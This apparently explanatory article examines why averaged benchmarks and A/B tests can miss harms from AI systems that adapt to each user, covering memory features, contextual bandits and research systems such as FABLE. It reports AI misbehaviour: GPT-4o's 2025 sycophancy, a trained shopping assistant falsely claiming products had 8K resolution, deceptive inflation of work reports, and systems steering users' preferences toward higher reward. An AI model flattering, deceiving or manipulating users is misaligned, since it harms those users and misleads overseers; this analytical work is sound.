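# Why population-level safety tests can miss harms from AI systems that adapt to each user

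## What population-level tests measure and how AI systems adapt to one person

A population-level test of an AI system produces one figure for that system over many prompts or many people. Developers use such tests to decide whether a new version of a chatbot is good and safe enough to release. One figure makes sense if the system is the same for everybody, which was nearly true of early chatbots. Two people who typed the same words got answers from the same model working from the same information, and any difference was due to chance. The large chatbots now keep records about their users and draw on those records when they answer, so two people who type the same words may get different answers because of what each of them told the system earlier.

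Some systems also learn from how a person reacts. Such a system could come to treat one person badly while its average results stay good.

### Benchmarks and A/B tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. The tester runs the model on every prompt, scores each answer (often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail) and reports the mean. A safety benchmark might consist of several hundred requests for help with crimes, scored by the share the model refuses. Because the prompts stay fixed, anyone can repeat the test and compare different models or versions of the same model. Testers can include rare situations and run the whole test before the model is released. Each prompt usually starts a new conversation, with no information about the user.

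In an A/B test, a company randomly splits some of its users into two groups, leaves group A with the old version, gives group B the new one, and compares an outcome such as ratings or time spent. The result is group B's mean minus group A's. Because assignment is random, large groups will be much alike in age, temperament and everything else, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Statisticians call the result an estimate of the average treatment effect, which is the mean difference in outcome between people given a change and people not given it. Large A/B tests can detect effects far too small for anyone to notice otherwise, but the mean can rise even when some people do worse.

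OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested updates to ChatGPT at the time before releasing them widely. OpenAI ran each candidate model through sets of test prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and through safety evaluations. The safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users but also covered high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Staff experts also spent time talking to the model. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test and assessed the results using "aggregate metrics": thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

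OpenAI published this account because the process had failed. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive acts. Results on the prompt sets had generally looked good, and users in the A/B test had seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. The company launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later.

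According to OpenAI, nobody had built a pre-release test for sycophancy, and the A/B test lacked the signals to show it. Those missing measurements need not have anything to do with averaging across users, and the update changed one shared model for everyone, so the episode is limited evidence about systems that adapt to each person. It does show that a model can get good results on both kinds of test and still behave in a way that the company considers bad enough to reverse within days. OpenAI had also seen cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

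### Where a system keeps what it knows about a person

Per-user adaptation is any change in a system's behaviour towards one person that depends on what the system has recorded or learned about that person. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the field, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an ordinary agent as choosing its next action *a* by a rule π(*a* | *s*, *h*), where *s* is the current situation and *h* is the agent's internal state, including what has happened so far. A personalised agent uses π(*a* | *s*, *h*, *p*), where *p* is the preferences of one user, so the same task can end differently for different people. Systems differ in where they store *p* and in what can change it.

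The simplest way to adapt an AI system to one person is with a stored profile, which is text about the user that the software adds to every prompt. One example is ChatGPT's custom instructions, where people write what the chatbot should know and how it should respond. A profile is easy to inspect and does not change until someone edits it.

With memories, the system writes the record itself by saving details from conversations, and it later retrieves the ones that seem relevant. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its latest memory design, gives the example of a user who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist, but with memory it names the trigger that fits the user's camera housing. The model is the same in both cases and only its input differs.

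A learned layer is a small program that sits around a fixed model and decides how to use it. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FABLE. Before each reply, FABLE jointly chooses whether to consult memory, whether to look something up or ask the user a question, and how to present the answer. Afterwards it receives a single score between −1 and 1 for the whole exchange and adjusts its estimates for that user. This is a form of bandit learning, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it picked. Since the layer does not touch the model's internals, it works with commercial models that outsiders cannot modify. The narrower system in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) has six fixed teaching styles. It shows a student two answers in different styles and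 learns from which one the student picks.

The last option is to adjust the model's weights separately for each user. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine the model's behaviour. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which avoids retraining the whole model. It leaves a large weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds to it the product *BA* of two thin matrices, so each user's part, called an adapter, is a small fraction of the whole. *PLUME* (2026), which proposes a leaner method, describes the storage needed for one adapter per user as prohibitive when there are many users, and adds that results tend to be unstable for people who have supplied little data.

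A good phone has 12 to 16 gigabytes of working memory, which is just enough to run a model made for phones, and training the model takes far more. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, describes a second network that takes examples of a user's requests and preferred responses as input and produces the adapter with no training on the phone.

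### What the large chatbots use in late 2026

Many people now use AI systems that keep profiles or memories of them. OpenAI first let ChatGPT save memories in April 2024, and in spring 2025 it let the model draw on past chats as well as saved memories. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can now draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and country.

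Anthropic's chatbot Claude saves memories as a set of topics during the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for free and individual paid accounts and off by default for organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) reports that free users got memory only in March 2026. Claude stores sensitive subjects such as health or religion only if the user opts in, and it never stores some information, such as immigration status.

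Google's Gemini recalls past chats by default. In January 2026, Google also gave people the option to link their Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data, which *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) presented as a step towards a more "proactive" assistant. This first required a paid plan, but Google's *Gemini Drops* now lists personalised help across Google apps as free in the United States. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google did not add a page where people can see and correct what Gemini has stored until November.

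On the public evidence, chatbots that adapt through learned layers or per-user weights are still mainly a research topic. The help pages for ChatGPT and Claude describe information that the system saves, summarises and looks up, but they don't describe separate weights for each customer or a score that the system optimises for each customer. Recommender systems, however, have long used bandit methods to choose what each person sees.

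### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses data from real accounts to show how much ChatGPT's memory system records and who decides what it records. The researchers recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users through the survey platform Prolific, mostly from Europe and the United States. Each had at least 100 conversations spread over at least 90 days. The participants obtained their chat histories under the GDPR, the European data protection law that entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and donated the files to the study. The researchers searched the files for every use of the internal tool that writes memories and found 2,050 entries from 65 of the 80 people, or about 32 for each of those 65.

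Only 84 of those entries (4%) followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they will have missed a few that users worded differently, but too few to change the result much.

They classified the contents with a language model, GPT-4o, and checked a sample by hand. By this count, 28% of entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health. These shares are rough because the human checkers agreed with the model only 74% of the time. Over half of the participants had at least one specially protected item stored, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not store sensitive information unless asked.

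Psychological content appeared in 52% of entries, the figure that has drawn the most attention, and human checkers agreed with the model far more often here (93%). The category is broad. Nearly three quarters of these entries recorded a "desire", which includes any preference or goal, so a preference for short answers would presumably count. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all entries. Some examples are still intimate, such as one user's fear of failure over career decisions and another's loneliness despite having friends and family.

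Dash and colleagues report that 84% of memory entries were grounded in users' own text, but this is a lenient test of accuracy because it measures how many of a memory's words also appear anywhere in the user's history. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of entries as directly stated or fairly paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

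OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature. The older version added notes to a list. In the design introduced in June 2026, a background process reads many past conversations and keeps revising a general picture of the user. Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave things out. The exact percentages from the study therefore describe only the earlier version. But that version already usually recorded information without users asking it to, and the new one depends on doing so.

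### Adapting to a person, optimising for a person, harming a person

People often confuse these three. In the memory study, Dash and colleagues documented adaptation, as when ChatGPT stores that someone is vegetarian and later suggests vegetarian dinners. This process doesn't score the person's reaction or optimize for a higher score.

Per-user optimisation adds a reward, a number the system is tuned to raise, such as thumbs-up ratings, clicks or time spent. The system then moves towards whatever scores best with that person. Jin and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that prompts and memory mainly expose information about a user to the model, and that a rule written in a prompt doesn't change even when the user's later reactions contradict it. FABLE, by contrast, revises its choices after every reaction.

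Both of these are distinct from harm, which occurs when the adaptation leaves a person worse off than they would have been without it.

Adaptation can do this without any reward. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*, gives the example of a chatbot that learns about someone's health in one conversation and lets it influence financial advice in another. Optimisation can be entirely welcome, such as when a user dislikes needless questions and the layer learns to stop asking them.

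A reward measures a user's reaction, which is only a proxy for how well the user is doing. Even demonstrations favourable to personalisation show this gap. When Jin and colleagues tested FABLE on a benchmark of agent tasks, the personalised reward rose by 0.077 and the fit to each simulated user's preferred answer length rose by 0.281, but it was unclear from the data whether the agent completed more of its tasks. The target of the tutoring system with six teaching styles is the answer that the student would like best. If the method works, a student who likes to be handed the solution would get more and more solutions, and might learn less. Xu and colleagues' formula for the ideal personalised agent maximises feedback that reflects the user's "satisfaction or alignment", but maximising satisfaction could lead to different behaviour from maximising alignment.

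Adaptation and optimisation are hard to separate in commercial chatbots. A company can train one shared model on all users' ratings and then give it each user's history, and the model may behave somewhat as if the company had tuned it to that user. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to the use of memory. Advertising also connects adaptation with optimisation. ChatGPT has carried advertisements since February 2026, and Yildirim reports that OpenAI can use past conversations and memories to choose them for users who allow it. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence the answers.

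When companies test a system's memory, they mostly check whether it works. OpenAI evaluates whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows the user's preferences and detects when a stored fact is out of date. A system could do well on all of these tests and still leave the person worse off. Anthropic mentions safeguards and evaluations meant to keep users of Claude's memory safe but gives no results.

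We therefore need to find out when optimising for a person's reactions harms that person, and whether a benchmark or an A/B test would show the harm. Neither answer is obvious, because reactions may track people's interests well enough in most settings, and a harm that is common or severe enough will move an average.

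## How a system learns what works on one user

A standard way to optimise for one person's reactions is a contextual bandit, a learning method that picks an action, receives the reward for that action only, and adjusts its later picks. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, because a gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts can learn about each one only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the method also bases its picks on the situation, which can include who the user is.

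### The loop

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, worked out the method for choosing news stories on Yahoo's front page. Each visit is one round:

1. Context: the system turns what it knows about the visitor and the available articles into a list of numbers, *x*.
2. Action: it picks one article, using its estimates from earlier rounds.
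3. Reward: it records 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise.
4. Update: it revises its estimates for the article it showed, and uses the new estimates in the next round.

The system cannot observe whether the visitor would have clicked on the other articles. In ordinary supervised training, every example comes with the right answer. A bandit has only the results of its own choices, so a bad early choice can leave it without the data it needs to correct itself.

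Li and colleagues estimated the chance that a visitor clicks on article *a* as *x*·*θ*ₐ, where *x* describes the visitor and *θ*ₐ is a list of weights for the article. Because similar visitors get similar estimates, clicks from one teenager also affect what the system shows to similar teenagers. On records of more than 33 million events at Yahoo, this method got 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that ignored context.

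With a chatbot, the context could be the user's message and history, the action a type of reply, and the reward a thumbs-up.

### Exploration, regret and Thompson sampling

A greedy system always picks the action with the highest estimated success rate, so it can get stuck on an inferior one. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, give an example with three actions that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The system starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the worst action first and succeeds twice, its estimate for that action rises above 50% and will probably stay there, so it may never try the other two.

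The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an action that doesn't currently look best in order to learn more about it. Exploration has a price, because each experiment on a user is also a real reply to that user. Regret measures this price. Over *T* rounds it is

*R*(*T*) = E[Σ *r*ₜ(*a*ₜ\*)] − E[Σ *r*ₜ(*a*ₜ)],

where *a*ₜ is the action the system chose in round *t*, *a*ₜ\* is the action with the highest expected reward in that round, and E means the expected value. A system with low regret has quickly found the actions that score best. If the reward is a thumbs-up, low regret means that the system is good at getting thumbs-ups and nothing more.

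Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 and was originally meant for clinical trials, is a simple way to explore. When rewards are 0 or 1, the system keeps two numbers for each action *k*: *α*ₖ, which is one plus the number of successes, and *β*ₖ, which is one plus the number of failures. Together they define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate between 0 and 1 is. Beta(1,1), the starting point, is flat. In each round, the system

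- draws a random success rate *θ*ₖ from Beta(*α*ₖ, *β*ₖ) for every action,
- chooses the action with the highest draw, and
- after seeing the reward *r*, adds *r* to *α* and 1 − *r* to *β* for the chosen action only.

The mean of the distribution is *α*/(*α* + *β*). An action with few tries has a wide distribution and sometimes produces a high draw, so the system tries it again. As results accumulate, the distribution narrows and the system explores less. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with one action that succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, another that succeeded 400 times in 1,000, and a third that succeeded twice in five. Thompson sampling would pick the first about 82% of the time, the third about 18% and the second almost never. A rule that explored at random would waste half its exploratory tries on the second.

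According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the expected regret of Thompson sampling with *K* actions over *T* rounds grows no faster than √(*KT* ln *T*), up to a constant factor. Since this bound grows more slowly than *T*, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The result assumes that the success rates stay fixed.

Li and colleagues used a different rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each article's estimate and picks the article with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the system gathers data about that article in similar contexts.

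### Two users who reward different replies

Suppose a chatbot can respond to a user's plans by agreeing or by giving a candid assessment. User A gives a thumbs-up to 80% of agreeing replies and 50% of candid ones. For User B, these rates are reversed. The chatbot starts with a Beta(1,1) prior for each type of reply, tries each type ten times with each user, and gets exactly the expected number of thumbs-ups.

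| Data used | Agreeing reply | Candid reply | Chance that the next reply agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A only | 8 of 10: Beta(9,3), mean 0.75 | 5 of 10: Beta(6,6), mean 0.50 | 91% |
| User B only | 5 of 10: Beta(6,6), mean 0.50 | 8 of 10: Beta(9,3), mean 0.75 | 9% |
| Both users together | 13 of 20: Beta(14,8), mean 0.64 | 13 of 20: Beta(14,8), mean 0.64 | 50% |

The last column is the probability that a random draw from the first distribution exceeds one from the second. For user A, the chatbot might draw 0.71 for agreement and 0.58 for candour, in which case it agrees. If A gives a thumbs-up, the distribution for agreement becomes Beta(10,3), with a mean of 0.77, and the one for candour doesn't change. After a thumbs-down it would be Beta(9,4), with a mean of 0.69, and the chatbot would still be more likely to choose agreement. The ten candid replies that A has received so far have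 an expected total of 10 × 0.3 = 3 fewer thumbs-ups than ten agreeing replies would have had, and this shortfall is the regret.

A chatbot that learns from both users' pooled ratings and can't tell the users apart finds no difference between agreement and candour, because each gets a thumbs-up 65% of the time, the average of 80% and 50%. If a separate chatbot learns from each user, user A will eventually get agreement almost every time, user B will get candour almost every time, and both will give a thumbs-up to about 80% of replies.

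The shared policy's regret depends on what it is compared with. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) explains that contextual regret compares a system with the best rule for matching actions to contexts instead of the best single action. No single type of reply gets a thumbs-up more than 65% of the time, so the shared policy has no regret when compared with the best single action. But it gets 0.15 fewer thumbs-ups per reply than a rule that gives each user the type of reply they prefer. A company that wants more thumbs-ups therefore has a good reason to personalise.

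The overall share of agreeing replies might not change. If the shared policy agrees half the time and both users write equally often, the share is 50% before and after personalisation. A test that reported only this share would miss that user A went from hearing agreement half the time to hearing it nearly always. We can't tell from these figures whether the change is bad for A, whose plans may be good.

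### FABLE, a bandit around a language-model agent

In the example, the chatbot needed 20 ratings from one person to choose between two replies. An agent has far more options, and most people rarely rate anything. To address this problem, Jin and colleagues designed FABLE, a per-user bandit layered around a fixed language model.

In its main test, FABLE chose among 18 actions, which were all the combinations of two memory settings, three ways of getting information and three styles of reply. A larger version has 180. Learning about each combination separately would take too long, so FABLE breaks actions into parts. If a user gives a low rating to a reply that came with a needless question, the rating lowers the score of every action that includes asking a question. The model of the reward is

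E[*y*] = *b*(*c*, *a*) + *φ*(*c*, *a*)·*θ* − *λ* cost(*c*, *a*).

Here *y* is the rating, from −1 to 1, for action *a* in context *c*. The default score *b* reflects what usually works, such as confirming before a risky step. The cost covers burdens such as tool calls and interruptions, and *λ* sets its weight. The list *φ* describes the parts of the action and how they combine with each other and with the context. Designers fix *b*, the cost, *λ* and *φ* in advance, so FABLE learns only *θ*, which records how this user's preferences differ from the default. It uses Thompson sampling, with a normal distribution over *θ* in place of the beta distributions.

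FABLE also learns from preferences that a user states before the first task, a step Jin and colleagues call onboarding. If a user says they prefer short answers, FABLE treats this as a few imaginary ratings in favour of short answers. Real ratings can later outweigh these, which is useful because people may be wrong about what they will like.

Before each choice, software outside FABLE lists the permitted actions, and FABLE picks only from that list. For example, a user can forbid the use of memory. Jin and colleagues chose the list over a heavy penalty for forbidden actions because a high random draw could outweigh a penalty. Ratings can't change the list, so it could also serve as a safeguard.

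Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, FABLE's regret after *n* rounds is at most of order *d*^(3/2)√*n*, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the number of features in *φ*. They assume that the formula above is correct and that the user's tastes don't change. They measure regret against the best permitted action in the situations that actually arose, so if FABLE's early replies changed what the user later asked for, that change would not itself add to the regret.

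The main test used simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop, a telecoms company and a bank. Jin and colleagues assigned each run one of two profiles, which favoured either brief answers or explanations. In each run, FABLE learned on 20 tasks, and the researchers then froze it and tested it on 20 more. Completing the task counted for 75% of the score and matching the preferred length for 25%, minus a small penalty for the action.

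| Measure | Agent without FABLE | Agent with FABLE | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised reward | 0.563 | 0.640 | +0.077 (0.027 to 0.127) |
| Fit to preferred length | 0.435 | 0.717 | +0.281 (0.210 to 0.354) |
| Share of tasks completed | 0.608 | 0.625 | +0.017 (−0.046 to 0.079) |

The effect on completed tasks is unclear because the last interval includes zero. The effect also varied by domain, with the share of completed tasks falling from 85% to 73% for the airline and rising from 48% to 62% for the telecoms company.

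Most of the improvement in fit came from the head start. A version with the head start that never learned from ratings scored 0.693 for fit, and learning during use added only 0.024. Removing the head start lowered the score by 0.163. This is weak evidence for fast learning from ratings, though 20 tasks is little time to learn, and all the preferences were synthetic.

### Learning from corrections and changing the weights

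A correction is much more informative than a rating because the system learns what to do instead, not just how good one reply was. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAHF, an agent that learns from corrections without changing any weights. If a request is unclear and PAHF's memory doesn't contain the answer, it asks a question before acting. If the user objects afterwards ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"), a language model turns the objection into a short note, then adds it to PAHF's memory for that user or uses it to replace an outdated note.

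Liang and colleagues tested PAHF with simulated users who had unusual tastes. The agent learned each user's preferences, then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the preferences and repeated both steps. In the household tasks, with 40 users, PAHF chose correctly 70.5% of the time in the first test and 68.8% in the second. An agent without memory was correct 32.3% and 44.8% of the time.

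One agent could ask questions but never received corrections. It scored 54.1% in the first test and only 35.7% in the second, where it did worse than the agent without memory. Once it had a saved note, it stopped asking and kept acting on outdated information. In the shopping tasks, however, it did better than the agent without memory in both tests.

PAHF moves towards whatever the user stops objecting to, even though it has no numerical reward to maximize and so isn't a bandit. Its notes are at least much easier for a person to read than a list of learned weights.

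Other researchers change the model itself while people are using it. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that attempt each task once and receive one score and one comment as feedback. A single attempt doesn't show whether another approach would have worked better, so the system makes seven more attempts in copies of the workspace after the user has moved on. A frozen copy of the original model turns the user's feedback into a marking scheme and grades these attempts. The system then adjusts the deployed model's weights to favour the better ones.

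On a stream of 1,800 AI research tasks, this raised the average score by 10.7 points out of 100 compared with the same model without learning. Learning from the single live attempt gained 5.6 points, and the better of two methods that stored experience as text gained 2.5. On 2,000 office tasks, the corresponding changes were +4.5, −0.4 and +0.9 points. A language model with a hidden scoring guide played the user, and the office tasks drew on files from five different job roles. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a type of work from sparse feedback, but it is weaker evidence about learning one person's tastes.

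A system may not need users to rate its replies, because it can learn from ordinary conversation. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes its reward from the user's next message. A second model uses that message to score the previous reply +1, 0 or −1. A repeated question, for instance, counts against the reply. The system also extracts hints from the user's corrections, and it updates its weights using both the scores and the hints. In tests with simulated users from several professions, it adapted to individual preferences in about 10 sessions, faster than methods based on memory or stored skills.

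### Which assistants are bandits?

The term "bandit" fits only some adaptive assistants. It fits those that choose among actions and update based on a reward, as FABLE and Yahoo's news box do. It fits loosely when ratings are used to update a model's weights, since the "action" is then a whole text or a long series of steps. It doesn't fit a memory that only adds facts to the prompt, because no reward is involved.

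Not every bandit adapts to individual users. *OLIVIA* (2026) puts a contextual bandit around a frozen agent to improve the agent's choice of steps, but Jin and colleagues class it as one shared policy for carrying out tasks. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a personal version from research that tunes a small learned part of the prompt for each user.

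Among products, bandits are best documented in recommendation and advertising. Russo and colleagues listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe as users of Thompson sampling by 2017, though not always to learn about individuals. Cursor, which makes a code editor, also learns from live rewards. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains Tab on which suggestions people accept or reject, and releases new versions throughout the day. But it describes one shared model that keeps improving, not a separate model for each programmer.

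ChatGPT combines a memory for each user with a reward for users in general, and OpenAI has described no per-user reward. Among other improvements, OpenAI reports that the memory has become better at following preferences, rising from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. That figure measures how well ChatGPT follows known preferences, not how satisfied users are.

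The model that reads those memories did learn from rewards. OpenAI says that in training it rates the model's responses using several reward signals, then adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. These signals have included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in the April 2025 update.

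A shared model trained to please people in general may still act as if tuned to one user once it can read that user's history. Yahoo's system, for example, used the same weights for everyone but personalised its output using context that described each visitor. If a company trains a chatbot on ratings of replies it wrote with access to users' memories, the model could learn that people with a certain kind of history rate agreement highly. It would then agree with a new user who has a similar history from their first conversation, before they have rated anything. OpenAI may use chats and saved memories to improve its models when a user leaves the relevant setting on, but it hasn't said publicly whether its training pairs memories with ratings in this way.

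## How learning from a person's responses can become steering

In the example with two users, user A's thumbs-up rate for agreeing replies stayed at 80%. Bandit methods usually assume that people's tastes stay fixed like this, so the system only has to discover them. But if replies affect the person who reads them, as they can, a system can also raise its reward by changing that person to respond more favourably to what it does.

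*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a recommender whose designers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, but the designers want only better predictions. Krueger et al. call any change that a system causes in its own input data "auto-induced distributional shift". Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

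A system's reward can also diverge from a person's interests even if the person's tastes stay the same. This happens if the person approves of what the system did before knowing the results, or can't see what it did.

### Approval before the outcome

Most feedback on chatbots comes during or just after a conversation, before the user has acted on the advice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that training on such feedback favours whatever produces immediate approval. Advice that makes someone too hopeful can win that approval.

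Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a small language model they trained as a shopping assistant. Each simulated customer chose one of three products or bought nothing. A larger language model played the customers and judged which of two conversations was better. The researchers separately measured the real benefit to the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

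When the judge gave its verdict right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real benefit fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. One customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and the trained assistant claimed that two of the products had it when neither did.

The researchers then showed the judge a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement, before asking for a verdict. With this change, satisfaction and real benefit rose together. In a study with human participants, the assistant trained with hindsight also did better on both measures. Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so raising false hopes no longer improves the verdict.

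### Facts the person cannot see

False claims about resolution paid off partly because the assistant had the product data and the customer didn't. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the general case, in which people judge a system from only part of what it does. Let *J* be the true average value of the system's behaviour and *J*ₒᵦₛ the average value that people assign to it from what they can see. Training on people's judgements raises *J*ₒᵦₛ. Suppose that the behaviour with the highest *J*ₒᵦₛ is not the behaviour with the highest *J*. The paper proves that the behaviour people rate best must then show at least one of two faults when compared with the truly best behaviour:

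- Deceptive inflation: people overestimate the system more, and *J*ₒᵦₛ is higher.
- Overjustification: people underestimate the system less, but *J* is lower, because the system sacrifices real value to look good.

For example, deceptive inflation occurs when a research assistant leaves its failed searches out of a report, making its work look more thorough than it was. Overjustification occurs when it adds ten pages describing every check it made, though the user would rather have saved the time.

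People differ in what they check. If one user opens every cited source and another never does, an invented source would reduce only the first user's approval. A system that learns from each user separately could pick up this difference.

### When the system can change its judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when a system can change the person who judges it. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. At each step *t*, the system is in a state *s*ₜ, takes an action *a*ₜ, moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ and receives a reward *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁). The system tries to maximise the sum of rewards over a horizon of *H* steps, and the reward function *R* stays the same throughout.

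Carroll and his co-authors add a variable *θ*ₜ for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two things now depend on it. The reward becomes *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), so the same action can get a different score from the same person at a different time. And the next cognitive state depends on the system's action, through the transition rule *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *θ*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *θ*ₜ, *a*ₜ). If people score each step as they feel at that moment, as they do with clicks, the system maximises

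*U* = Σ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

The system's actions thus affect both what happens and the standard by which the person scores it.

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100 as long as he keeps seeing them. If doing nothing scores 0, showing them at every step for *H* steps scores −100 + 100(*H* − 1) in total, which is −100 over one step, 0 over two and +800 over ten. Over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start.

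Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how the person's cognitive state changes under the system with how it would have changed if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if these two courses of change differ under every optimal policy. A system can respond to this incentive without a concept of manipulation, because it only has to find sequences of actions that score well.

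*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for learning from individuals but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' wishes towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them.

Better feedback doesn't fully solve this problem. The hindsight method above assumes that the customer's preferences stay fixed. If the system has changed them, hindsight makes the problem worse, because the changed person looks back and approves. Scoring everything by the person's initial preferences, on the other hand, can discourage healthy change. A therapy chatbot trained on a client's original preferences might go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

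Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective permits a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing, and in Bob's case no policy meets that condition, so the system can only do nothing.

Forbidding all influence would also be wrong, because people use tutors and therapists in order to change. The numbers in Bob's example could equally describe someone who hates the first week of exercise and is glad of every week after it. Carroll and colleagues point out that the mathematics alone can't show which influence is legitimate.

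### Longer horizons and short ones

Influencing a person often lowers reward at first and raises it later. If the initial loss is *c* and the later gain is *g* per step, influence increases total reward when more than *c*/*g* steps remain to collect the gain. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for people with two possible cognitive states, where the change is permanent. If the best average reward per step after the change exceeds the best without it by some fixed margin, a long enough horizon always creates an incentive for influence. A longer horizon also lets a system learn forms of influence that take many steps.

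A short horizon doesn't guarantee safety, though. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next step will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A contextual bandit chooses actions only for their immediate reward, but Krueger and colleagues show that short-sighted learners can still end up giving up immediate reward to change people in ways that bring more reward later. In their test, a learner repeatedly chooses between "defect" and "cooperate". Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A learner that maximizes only the current round's reward should always defect, and simple learning algorithms almost always did.

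The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. Selection had favoured learners whose actions happened to increase their later rewards. A company that repeatedly tests versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that retains the most users applies similar selection, even if each version learns only from immediate ratings.

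Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate without any selection. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time, even though it was set to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, when rewards were high. As a result, it overestimated what cooperating was worth in the current round. A per-user bandit could make the same mistake. If it keeps giving one type of reply and the user gradually comes to like it, the bandit will record only that this type of reply scores well.

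Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to rotate learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stays to benefit from changes it caused. This nearly eliminated the problem in most versions of the simple tests, but it didn't work well in their toy news recommender. Per-user optimisation instead keeps the learned settings with the same person indefinitely.

### Two squares and fifty rewards

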